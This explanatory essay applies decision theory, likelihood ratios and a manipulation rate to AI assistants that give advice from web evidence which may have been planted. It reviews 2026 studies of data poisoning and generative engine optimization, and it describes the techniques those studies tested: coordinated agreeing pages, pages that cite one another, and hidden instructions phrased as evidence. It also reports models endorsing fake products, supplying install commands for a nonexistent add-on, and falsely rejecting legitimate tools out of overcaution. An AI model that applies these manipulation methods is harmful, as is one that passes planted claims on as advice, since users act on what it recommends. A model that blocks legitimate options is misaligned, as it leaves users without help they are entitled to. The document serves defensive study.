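# Keeping AI recommendations cautious when the evidence may be adversarial

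## What is an assistant deciding when it turns evidence into advice?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions in ordinary prose. Before it replies, it may search the web, open documents or go through a user's records. People often want advice from it. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose. Some 22% use them for information about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

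Some of the people who write the pages an assistant reads want to influence its advice. A seller can publish glowing reviews on several sites under several names, and sellers have begun to write for assistants as well as for people. Planted evidence is material that someone publishes or inserts to change what an assistant recommends. It can be false, or it can be selected to mislead even though every sentence would pass a fact check. The assistant often cannot tell planted material from honest material by reading it, but the user still needs an answer.

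Most of the tools for this problem come from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its usual examples are dice and weather, which, unlike a seller, do not respond to the person choosing.

### From a page to a recommendation

The statistician Richard Royall distinguished three questions that people often confuse: whether some data are evidence for a claim, what to believe, and how to act. Mayo (2014), in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, describes this scheme to criticize it, but separating the questions is useful even to someone who shares her doubts. An adviser working from web pages has to decide what the pages show, how far to trust them, and what to recommend.

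The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a page counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of finding such a page if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 means that such a page is four times as likely to be found if the claim is true as if it is false, and a ratio of 1 means that the page has no bearing on the claim.

The likelihood ratio alone does not determine what to believe. Mayo repeats an old objection in which someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. That result is 52 times as probable if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds as it is if the deck is normal. Royall agrees that the card is strong evidence for a trick deck, but replies that a sensible person still doesn't believe the deck is a trick one, because that was so improbable to begin with.

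That starting probability is the prior, the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a claim deserves before the new evidence comes in. Bayes' rule expresses the prior as odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. Converting these back into a probability gives the posterior, the degree of belief that the claim deserves after the evidence.

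The ratio reflects how far the adviser trusts a page. A ratio of 4 fits a page whose author investigated the question and could have reached the other conclusion. If the author would have written the same words whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1, however well the page reads. So the adviser needs to judge how each page came to exist and how many pages share the same origin.

To make a recommendation, an assistant also needs utilities, which it cannot get by reading more evidence. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person who has to live with it. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Two patients with the same posterior can reasonably choose differently if one dreads the side effects more than the other.

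### A patient and three web pages

A patient asks an assistant whether to switch from a current treatment to a heavily promoted new one. The prior probability that the new treatment works for this patient is 20%. Switching is worth +10 if it works and −40 if it does not, because the patient would have given up a treatment that was working. Staying is worth 0. The patient can also first see a specialist, who will settle the question, but the money, time and delay involved subtract 6 from the outcome. If the new treatment works, the patient then switches, for a net value of +4. If it does not, the patient stays on the current treatment, for a net value of −6.

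| Option | If the treatment works | If it does not | Expected utility at probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| See the specialist | +4 | −6 | 10p − 6 |
| Switch now | +10 | −40 | 50p − 40 |

Medicine has a standard way of reading such a table. When no further test is available, a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). With a benefit of 10 and a harm of 40, the patient should switch if the probability exceeds 80%.

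Being able to see a specialist first raises the threshold for switching at once from 80% to 85%. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between. For this patient, seeing the specialist is better than staying when p is above 60%, because 10p − 6 is then positive. Switching at once is better than seeing the specialist only when p is above 85%, because 50p − 40 then exceeds 10p − 6. The advice is therefore to stay if p is below 60%, see the specialist if it is between 60% and 85%, and switch if it is above 85%.

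The assistant then searches and finds three web pages that praise the treatment. An honest page would do so with probability 0.8 if the treatment works and 0.2 if it does not, so each page has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the assistant takes all three at face value, their combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. This raises the odds that the treatment works from 1:4 to 16:1, or a probability of 94%. Switching is now worth about +7.1, compared with +3.4 for the specialist.

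| Favourable pages | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Switch now | See the specialist | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | −30 | −4 | Stay |
| 1 | 4 | 50% | −15 | −1 | Stay |
| 2 | 16 | 80% | 0 | +2 | See the specialist |
| 3 | 64 | 94% | +7.1 | +3.4 | Switch |

The first page moves the posterior by 30 points without changing the advice, while the third moves it by only 14 but leads the assistant to advise skipping the specialist. Someone selling the treatment who knew these numbers could work out how many pages to pay for.

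### Three pages, perhaps one source

Multiplying the three ratios assumes that the pages have nothing in common beyond the truth about the treatment. Suppose instead that all three reprint one press release. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for grading search agents that define a source's "evidence root" as the place its support ultimately comes from, and treat sources with the same root as one. If the press release is an honest assessment, the three pages together carry a ratio of 4, so the posterior is 50% and the patient should stay.

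Sources can also be partly dependent, somewhere between full independence and pure copying. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) start from a known result that when errors follow a normal distribution with a common variance and correlation ρ, k sources count as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as one and a half. For yes-or-no reports, they build a model in which a source is right or wrong about the truth, and each report repeats the source with occasional errors of its own. With the patient's numbers in that model (reports that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors), three favourable pages from one source have a combined likelihood ratio of about 9. The posterior is then 70%, so even this moderate dependence is enough to change the recommendation to seeing the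 specialist.

Discounting evidence can also make an assistant less accurate. Shao and colleagues told language models to count each source once, in a setting where errors in reports from the same source were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their probabilities moved further from the correct posterior.

Without special instructions, some models rely heavily on how many pages repeat a claim. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed language models false claims about invented people, so the models had only the reports to go on. Replacing one report with three identical reprints raised the share of false claims accepted from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Both are small models, and a note saying that the reprints all came from one wire story made no significant difference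 to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted none of the claims once it had the note. The names of the outlets also mattered, as Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet. This suggests that a seller could sway such a model more easily by placing a claim on three websites than by repeating it on one.

A stronger model can recognise that two papers share an origin and still fail to use that fact when it weighs the evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) examined this with published clinical trials, where one trial often yields several papers. One case concerned the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. Asked directly which of two further papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten calls. In five separate calls that asked it to weigh the evidence, it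 marked a second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration every time. The same thing happened with a drug for asthma and another for kidney disease. Recognising where a paper comes from is part of the trust step, but in these cases the model did not use the result in the sum.

### What a seller adds to ordinary error

Errors in honest evidence, such as the migraine papers, can be frequent and correlated, but nobody chooses where they occur. In manipulated evidence, someone chooses the errors, correlates them on purpose, and places them where they will change the decision.

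Selective presentation can mislead an assistant even when every review is honest. Suppose the seller sends the treatment to ten honest reviewers, then pushes three favourable verdicts to the top of the search results and leaves the rest where the assistant won't see them. The seller is almost certain to get at least three favourable verdicts if the treatment works, and still has a 32% chance of getting them if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for what the assistant sees is therefore about 3 instead of 64, and the posterior is 44%. With twenty reviewers to pick from, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the posterior to 24%, hardly above the prior.

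This is close to Mayo's complaint against Royall, that comparing likelihoods alone ignores how somebody selected the data. For the patient's question, the adviser can meet this complaint by including the seller's selection in the probabilities, as the calculation above does. But this requires knowing that a seller chose the reviews and how many there were to choose from, and the assistant can't tell either from the three pages it sees.

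True material can also mislead groups of assistants that check one another. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which several agents read the same feed and accepted the rumour it suggested more than half the time. Neither majority voting nor review by a judge with access to the original material brought acceptance below 50%.

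In machine learning, at least, we can quantify how much worse deliberate error is than random error. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) explains that under noise a random process decides which training examples can be corrupted, while a poisoner has a budget and picks the targets. If the corruption only flips labels, a learner with enough data can cope with rates arbitrarily close to one half. If an opponent can rewrite the whole example, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the rate of corruption reaches ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9% for an error of 10%.

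The proof, which bears on the patient's case, starts with two candidate rules that agree everywhere except on one rare kind of example, which turns up with probability ε. Whenever the opponent gets a turn, he submits that rare example with the wrong label. At the critical rate, the learner sees it with both labels equally often, so the data look the same whichever rule is true, and more data of the same sort cannot help. This opponent is weaker than a seller in one respect, because chance decides when he may act.

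Whether the errors are targeted accounts for much of the rest. In image recognition, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) compared small disturbances designed to fool a classifier with random ones five times as large, and the random ones typically fooled it on fewer than 5% of images. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable effect with text. Models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match an answer already plausible to the model than when equally frequent errors do not. One stray favourable page would not have changed the advice to the patient, but a seller has no reason to publish only one.

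The single number to track for the worst case is the manipulation rate, m, which is the probability that the evidence in hand was planted and would look the same whatever the truth. If m is 0, the posterior is 94% and switching is worth +7.1. If m is 1, the pages carry no information, so the posterior stays at the assistant's prior of 20% and switching is worth −30. For any m in between, the posterior is between 20% and 94%.

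### Not knowing the odds

Nobody can look up m, so the patient's question differs from a bet on dice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the difference with an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on red involves risk, because the outcome is uncertain but its probability is known to be one third. Many people prefer it to a bet on blue, which involves ambiguity because the probability could be anything from zero to two thirds.

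An adviser can represent ambiguity by replacing a single probability with the set of all probabilities it cannot rule out. The encyclopedia compares this set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. In the patient's case, one member might think the pages are almost certainly honest while another suspects a marketing campaign, so their posteriors could fall on different sides of 60% or 85%.

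It is disputed whether preferring known odds is rational. According to the encyclopedia, Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people treat the urn like a bet in ordinary life, where whoever offers the bet probably has an advantage and it is wise to assume that the odds can be rigged. On that reading, people avoid ambiguity because they suspect an opponent, and a model with precise probabilities can account for their behavior. Such suspicion is reasonable when the evidence is three glowing pages about a treatment that somebody is selling, though it may be misplaced with an urn in a laboratory.

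The assistant can use three families of rules. An adviser who follows the expected-utility rule assigns a single probability to each uncertain matter, including m, and picks the option with the highest average value. An ambiguity-averse adviser keeps the whole set of probabilities and judges each option across that set by its worst expected utility (the maxmin rule) or its largest shortfall from the best available option (minimax regret). Before the patient acts on the 94%, an adviser using robust Bayesian analysis repeats the inference over a class of priors and data models to see how far that figure can move.

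## Do assistants pass planted evidence on as advice?

Three cases that became public in 2026 suggest that assistants do pass planted evidence on as advice, at least sometimes. In one, reporters at the state broadcaster China Media Group invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with features such as quantum-entanglement sensors and a needle-free blood glucose monitor. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that more than a dozen promotional articles went up on a platform for generative engine optimization (GEO), the trade of writing web content so that AI systems will pick it up. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband in answer to questions about wearable devices. ByteDance replied that GEO systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba replied that they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Even if Alibaba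 is right, a model that reasons soundly can still mislead shoppers when the pages it relies on are false.

Getting the invented disease bixonimania into chatbots took even less effort. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eyelid condition linked to screen use, mentioned it in a few blogs, and posted preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) about it. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the listed author worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and that the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that repeated the claim. When she described red eyelids, the chatbots first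 suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned blue light.

By her account, a peer-reviewed article later cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, with no evidence beyond her preprint, and she believes this made the models take it more seriously. She had also designed the test around the web archives that developers use for training. A chatbot with web search could have found her pages directly, but if the claim came in through training, it had become part of the model's prior, and an assistant giving advice would have no page to distrust.

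In November 2026, the company Podqi published a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary shopping questions about where to buy products from about 151 brands. Podqi planted no evidence for the test. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The sites impersonated real retailers, posed as defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment, and 9% warned the shopper away. Results were worst for small brands, perhaps because there are fewer honest pages about them. The sites' creators may have been targeting shoppers and search engines more than assistants, so not every site is strictly planted evidence.

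Incidents like these show that an assistant can pass on planted evidence, but not how often it will when it encounters it. Measuring that rate requires planting evidence under controlled conditions and counting how often the assistant passes it on.

### False advice in medical records

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a very large test of this kind, without web search, in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. An editorial reprinted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* gives its size as 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. The researchers used three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by doctors. One altered note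 told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt reports that the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the discharge notes but only 8.9% of the Reddit posts, and in about 32% of all the material. They did so even though they had been asked whether the text contained anything medically incorrect. A patient who asks for a summary of a discharge note gives the model no such hint.

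Clinical prose may explain only part of the gap between 46% and 9%, although Eyal Klang, one of the lead researchers, says that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The two sets also contained different claims. Doctors made up the errors in the discharge notes for the test, whereas the Reddit myths were already in circulation, and a model may well have seen them in training alongside their refutations.

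In a cleaner comparison, the researchers also varied the wording around a fixed claim, and authority had a small effect. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when a senior doctor endorsed the claim, and to 34% when the prompt warned of a chain of bad consequences for anyone who ignored it. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives an example in which the user claims to be the senior clinician. Most other rhetorical devices made the models less likely to accept the claim. Adding that many people supported it cut acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

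GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the small model Gemma-3-4B accepted about 64%. Models trained for medicine generally did worse than general-purpose ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. As Science-Based Medicine points out, the researchers could not tell whether a model correctly rejected a claim because it had checked it or because it tended to refuse. Developers have since replaced most of these models, including GPT-4o, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

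### When several pages agree

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether honest pages outweigh planted ones when an assistant can draw on several web pages. Their system, SearchGEO, replaces some real search results with planted ones. They wrote 44 questions, eleven each in health, finance, law and consumer IT. Each question had a reference answer and a named product or service that an imagined attacker wanted the assistant to recommend.

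Thirteen models answered every question seven times, once with clean results and once with each of six kinds of planted material. The planted pages took the first place or the first three places in a list of up to ten results, and the rest were genuine. An attack succeeded if the final answer endorsed, meaning recommended, the attacker's product. The results for seven of the models are below, in percent.

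| Model | All attacks | One page posing as an authority | Three pages that agree | Pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
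| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 |

The "all attacks" column also includes three cruder methods that seldom worked, which lowers its figures. One of them, hiding instructions to the assistant in the page, succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed hidden instructions 2.3% of the time, but the rate rose to 18.2% when the same hidden text was phrased as factual evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training has taught models to refuse commands that turn up in web pages, but not to doubt claims, such as those in a seller's glowing reviews.

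A follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash alone varied the number of planted pages. The endorsement rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two apparently distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single source up to three times left the rate about the same, and moving the planted pages up or down the list made no significant difference. This fits what Metales and colleagues saw in Llama 3.2, which accepted reprints from three outlets but not three copies from one. A reader who treated the three pages about the patient's treatment as independent would behave the same way.

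So these models do discount repetition, but they recognize it by the name on the page. This may also explain the apparent conflict with the medical study, where a claim of popularity made models more suspicious. "Many people support this" is a familiar sign of a weak argument, and it is absent when three pages each make the case separately.

Counting endorsements misses some of the influence. Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer had moved from the reference answer towards the attacker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the attacks that used pages citing one another and did not end in a recommendation, 15.0% still raised the score by at least 0.3 over the model's answer on clean results. Some of that is noise, but probably not most of it, since the figure was about 2.5% for hidden instructions, which had almost no effect on average.

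Asking the model to check its own answers would not have caught much either. On the consumer IT questions, GPT-5.4-mini graded the credibility of answers without knowing whether an attack had taken place, and gave the successfully manipulated ones an average of 0.30 out of 1. The models that wrote those answers gave them an average of 0.61.

### Models that resisted, and why

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the target in 264 attacked runs. It often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the clean ones. GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well with only 1.4 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely more on prior knowledge than on search results. In the terms of the patient's case, Claude lowered the likelihood ratio of the suspicious pages, while GPT relied on its prior. Relying on the prior works as long as the model already knows the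 field, but would be less useful for a treatment that came out last month. Searching more did not in itself protect a model, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per question and still endorsed the target in 9.1% of cases.

The researchers then tested two changes to the setup on three of the weaker models. Adding a prompt telling the models to scrutinize and cross-check sources reduced endorsement on all three, from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant, also reduced endorsement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7. For Gemini 3 Flash, endorsement rose slightly overall, and by 31.8 percentage points when the evidence was a single page posing as an authority. Chen and colleagues did not work out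 which part of OpenClaw was responsible.

All these rates assume that the planted page has already reached the top results, so they measure how an assistant handles manipulated evidence, not how often the assistant encounters it. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested. The team checked a sample of its judgments against Claude Opus 4.7 and found perfect agreement, and the pattern of results held when Claude rewrote the planted pages.

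### Does telling an agent to be careful help?

SearchGEO records whether an assistant ended up recommending a fake product, but little about how it got there. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, followed ten agents through the whole search. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, has 72,039 real web pages about consumer products, to which they added 770 planted pages promoting invented brands at three levels. At the first level, the pages only assert that the brand is good. At the second, they make the same claim within a natural-looking guide or ranking. At the third, they add apparent proof such as certifications, test reports and customer feedback. The brand, the false claim and the number of pages are the same at every level, so any difference in results comes from the presentation.

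Each agent answered 120 shopping questions at each level, in up to ten rounds of searching and reading. It did so once with a standard prompt and once with a cautionary prompt that warned about poisoned evidence. The table shows how often six of the ten agents endorsed the fake brand, as a percentage of the runs in which they came across it.

| Agent | Standard prompt, bare claim | Standard prompt, apparent proof | Cautionary prompt, bare claim | Cautionary prompt, apparent proof |
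|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 46.8 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 10.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 | 31.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 | 65.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

The cautionary prompt helped Kimi K3 a great deal and GPT-5.6 Sol hardly at all. Apparent proof fooled most agents more easily than bare claims did. It also made agents worse at recognising why the evidence was unreliable. Their average score for this, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.02 with bare claims to 0.33 with apparent proof under the standard prompt, and by about half a point under the cautionary prompt.

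These rates are far higher than those SearchGEO reports for models of similar or greater ability. Definitions account for some of the difference. Bi and colleagues count a weak recommendation such as "worth considering" as an endorsement, and they exclude runs in which the agent never saw the fake brand. The questions probably matter too. A shopper who asks for good fitness trackers expects a list, and an agent may add one more name to a list more readily than it would recommend a single unknown law firm. A score of zero on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

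### Why checking seldom rescued the answer

Bi and colleagues also recorded whether agents checked the fake brand. A strict check required the agent to search for independent information about the brand and then open a page that it had not yet seen and that the attacker had not planted. Agents did this in about 2% of the runs in which they encountered the brand under the standard prompt, and in 17% under the cautionary prompt.

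The rate of checking was the same at all three levels, yet endorsement under the cautionary prompt rose from 28.6% with bare claims to 38.6% with apparent proof. Bi and colleagues infer that checks were less likely to change the agent's conclusion when the planted pages looked better. Their direct evidence for this is limited, because only 23 runs under the cautionary prompt contained a strict check after the agent had taken up the fake brand. The agent dropped the brand in 9 of 11 such runs at the first level, 6 of 9 at the second and 2 of 3 at the third.

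That is 17 corrections out of 23, so checks usually worked, but they were rare. Even with the warning, about 83% of runs had no strict check, and those runs alone could account for the whole rise in endorsement. The model that graded the runs for Bi and colleagues rated the stronger agents more favorably than the strict definition does. For recovery after taking up a fake brand, it gave Kimi K3 an average of 1.89 out of 2 over 54 runs with the cautionary prompt, against 0.19 for GLM-4.7-Flash over 42. Some agents evidently corrected themselves in ways the strict definition misses, perhaps by comparing pages they had already opened.

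A casual check is also unlikely to reveal much, because an invented brand has no bad reviews. An agent that looks for independent coverage will find none, and it has to count that absence against a product that appears to have certifications and enthusiastic customers.

Explicit reasoning reduced endorsement in the two models where Bi and colleagues could switch it on and off. With the cautionary prompt, endorsement fell from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. Letting these two agents search in several rounds, instead of giving them one batch of pages, also reduced endorsement but did not reliably improve their understanding of what was wrong with the planted pages.

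Caution had drawbacks, though their size is uncertain. The warning added 1.8 searches or page visits per question and about a quarter more text for the model to process. Usefulness scores under attack fell for all ten agents, by between 0.01 and 0.27 on the same scale from 0 to 2. But the model that graded usefulness had no information about which brands were fake, so it could have rewarded confident recommendations of nonexistent products. That would explain why every agent scored higher for usefulness on poisoned searches than on clean ones. On clean searches, where this problem does not arise, the warning raised the score for some agents and lowered it for others.

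The models in these tests are already a generation or more behind, but newer models still have the problem. In a more recent experiment, nine models made 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time (Manic, 2026, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*). Only Claude Opus never did, and that doesn't settle much about subtler cases, since version 4.8 endorsed half of the well-documented fake brands it came across in HAE-GEO.

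### True pages about a different question

The planted pages described so far were false, but a seller may prefer true ones. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four standard benchmarks and rewrote each to look much the same but have a different answer. They then asked the agent the original question after adding pages that correctly answered the rewritten one. In their example, the user asks which film officially won Best Picture, and the agent finds a correct page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake.

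The researchers tested Tongyi Deep Research, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the xbench benchmark, where it gave the answer to the neighbouring question 27% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same benchmark. The true pages appeared in both models' search results in every run the researchers traced, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in 2.

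Gemini 3 Flash was the easiest of the 13 models to fool in SearchGEO, but on one benchmark its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with pages that state true facts about a nearby question. Such facts can be useful clues. We can therefore infer little about a model's resistance to one kind of manipulation from its resistance to another. These pages are hard to filter out because they are accurate and sometimes helpful, and the mistake lies in applying them to the wrong question.

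For the patient, the equivalent would be a sound trial of the new treatment in people with a milder form of the disease. An assistant that checks only whether a page is accurate would accept it, even though the trial's likelihood ratio for this patient may be close to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by prompting GPT-5 mini to keep the exact terms of the question in view and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The share of answers taken from the neighbouring question fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy recovered much less. The added pages lowered it by 12.0 points without the prompt and by 10.7 points with it. An agent can avoid copying the wrong answer and still be misled by it. In one case, Tongyi correctly identified a number on an added page as a molecular weight, when the question asked for a compound's catalogue number. It then searched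 for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong one.

### Rejecting the real thing

An assistant that never endorses a fake product may be good at telling fake from real, or it may just refuse a lot. To find out which, Chen and colleagues ran an extra test on add-ons for AI assistants, where a recommendation amounts to a command to install software. They wrote ten OpenClaw scenarios with serious consequences, such as booking travel without supervision, and gave them to the two models that had resisted best.

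With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases, although both exist, and gave a useful answer in none. This is false rejection, which means dismissing a legitimate option because of suspected manipulation. GPT-5.4-mini gave a well-judged answer in all 10 cases. When three planted pages all pointed to the same nonexistent add-on, Claude refused all 10 times, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake every time and gave the exact command to install it.

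GPT's failure was general. In 18 cases across three families of add-ons, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fabricated add-on 17 times and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted it 16 times, while Claude never did. Claude's false rejections were less widespread, with none in a few clean trials with another assistant program and with ordinary developer tools. They also stopped when the researchers rewrote four of the OpenClaw scenarios so that the add-on would only read information, though Claude still withheld a useful answer in three of the four. Its caution seems to have depended on what was at stake, which is sensible in principle, but it was just as cautious when nobody had planted anything.

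These numbers are small and the test covers one unusual product, but they change how the main results look. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed a planted product in 0.8% of the ordinary cases and in nearly all of the add-on cases, possibly because it had firm priors about the ordinary products and few about the add-on one. The patient's new treatment is closer to the add-on cases.

People have the same difficulty. *The Illusion of Choice*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared the decisions that people and AI agents made using an assistant that draws on retrieved documents. In one condition, the documents were poisoned and the assistant was instructed to slant its presentation of them. This attack lowered decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. It is stronger than a seller can usually mount, because it requires control over the assistant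 as well as the web pages.

Once new evidence came in, agents corrected their initial decision 93% of the time and people 40%. But agents were worse than people at judging whether manipulation had taken place. They reported it in 48% of cases where there was none, compared with 30% for people. Even if agents had caught every real case, they would have reported manipulation only about twice as often when it was present as when it was absent. An adviser who thinks there is a 20% chance that the evidence was planted should therefore raise that estimate to at most 34% when an agent reports manipulation.

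## Can an expected-utility adviser cope with planted evidence?

An expected-utility adviser can handle planted evidence without a special rule. It can treat planting as another possible explanation for three favourable pages, give that explanation a probability, the manipulation rate m, and apply Bayes' rule. The adviser has to judge m from what it knows about the market and the search engine, before it considers what the pages say.

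### Putting the manipulation rate into Bayes' rule

Suppose first that the treatment works. With probability 1 − m the pages are honest, and three honest pages all praise the treatment with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. With probability m a seller planted them, and then they certainly praise it. If the treatment does not work, three honest pages all praise it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, while planted pages praise it just the same. The likelihood ratio of three favourable pages is therefore

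(0.512(1 − m) + m) / (0.008(1 − m) + m).

| Manipulation rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | See the specialist | Switch now | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 94% | +3.4 | +7.1 | Switch |
| 1% | 28.8 | 88% | +2.8 | +3.9 | Switch |
| 5.5% | 8.6 | 68% | +0.8 | −5.9 | See the specialist |
| 10% | 5.2 | 57% | −0.3 | −11.7 | Stay |

As m rises, the advice changes from switching to seeing the specialist at about 1.5%, and from seeing the specialist to staying at about 8.5%. These thresholds are low because three honest reviewers would all praise a useless treatment only 0.8% of the time, so even if the chance of planting is just 1%, planting is a likelier explanation for such praise than honest error.

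Better reviewers would not help much. Even if honest pages were always right, the likelihood ratio could never exceed 1/m, because planted pages also appear for useless treatments. For this patient, switching immediately requires a ratio of about 23, so an adviser that estimates m at more than 4.4% should not recommend switching immediately, however many favorable pages it finds.

Finding favourable pages should also raise the adviser's estimate of the probability that someone planted them. An adviser who starts with m at 10% should raise that estimate to about 50% after finding three favourable pages. One who starts at 1% should raise it to 8.5%.

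### When agreement becomes suspicious

If the pages are honest and independent, each new favourable page multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4. This no longer holds if a seller may have planted the whole set. The next table keeps m at 10% and varies the number of pages, all of them favourable.

| Favourable pages | Ratio if surely honest | Ratio at m = 10% | Posterior | Probability of planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
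| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 42% | 26% |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 | 55% | 41% |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 | 57% | 51% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 | 33% | 84% |

After the third page, more agreement makes the treatment look worse. Ten honest reviewers who are each right 80% of the time would all praise a good treatment only 11% of the time, whereas a seller's ten pages always agree. At this manipulation rate the posterior never reaches 60%, so the patient should stay however many favourable pages the assistant finds. At m = 1% the effect sets in later. Three to six favourable pages justify switching, but a seventh lowers the posterior to just below 85%, and the advice returns to seeing the specialist.

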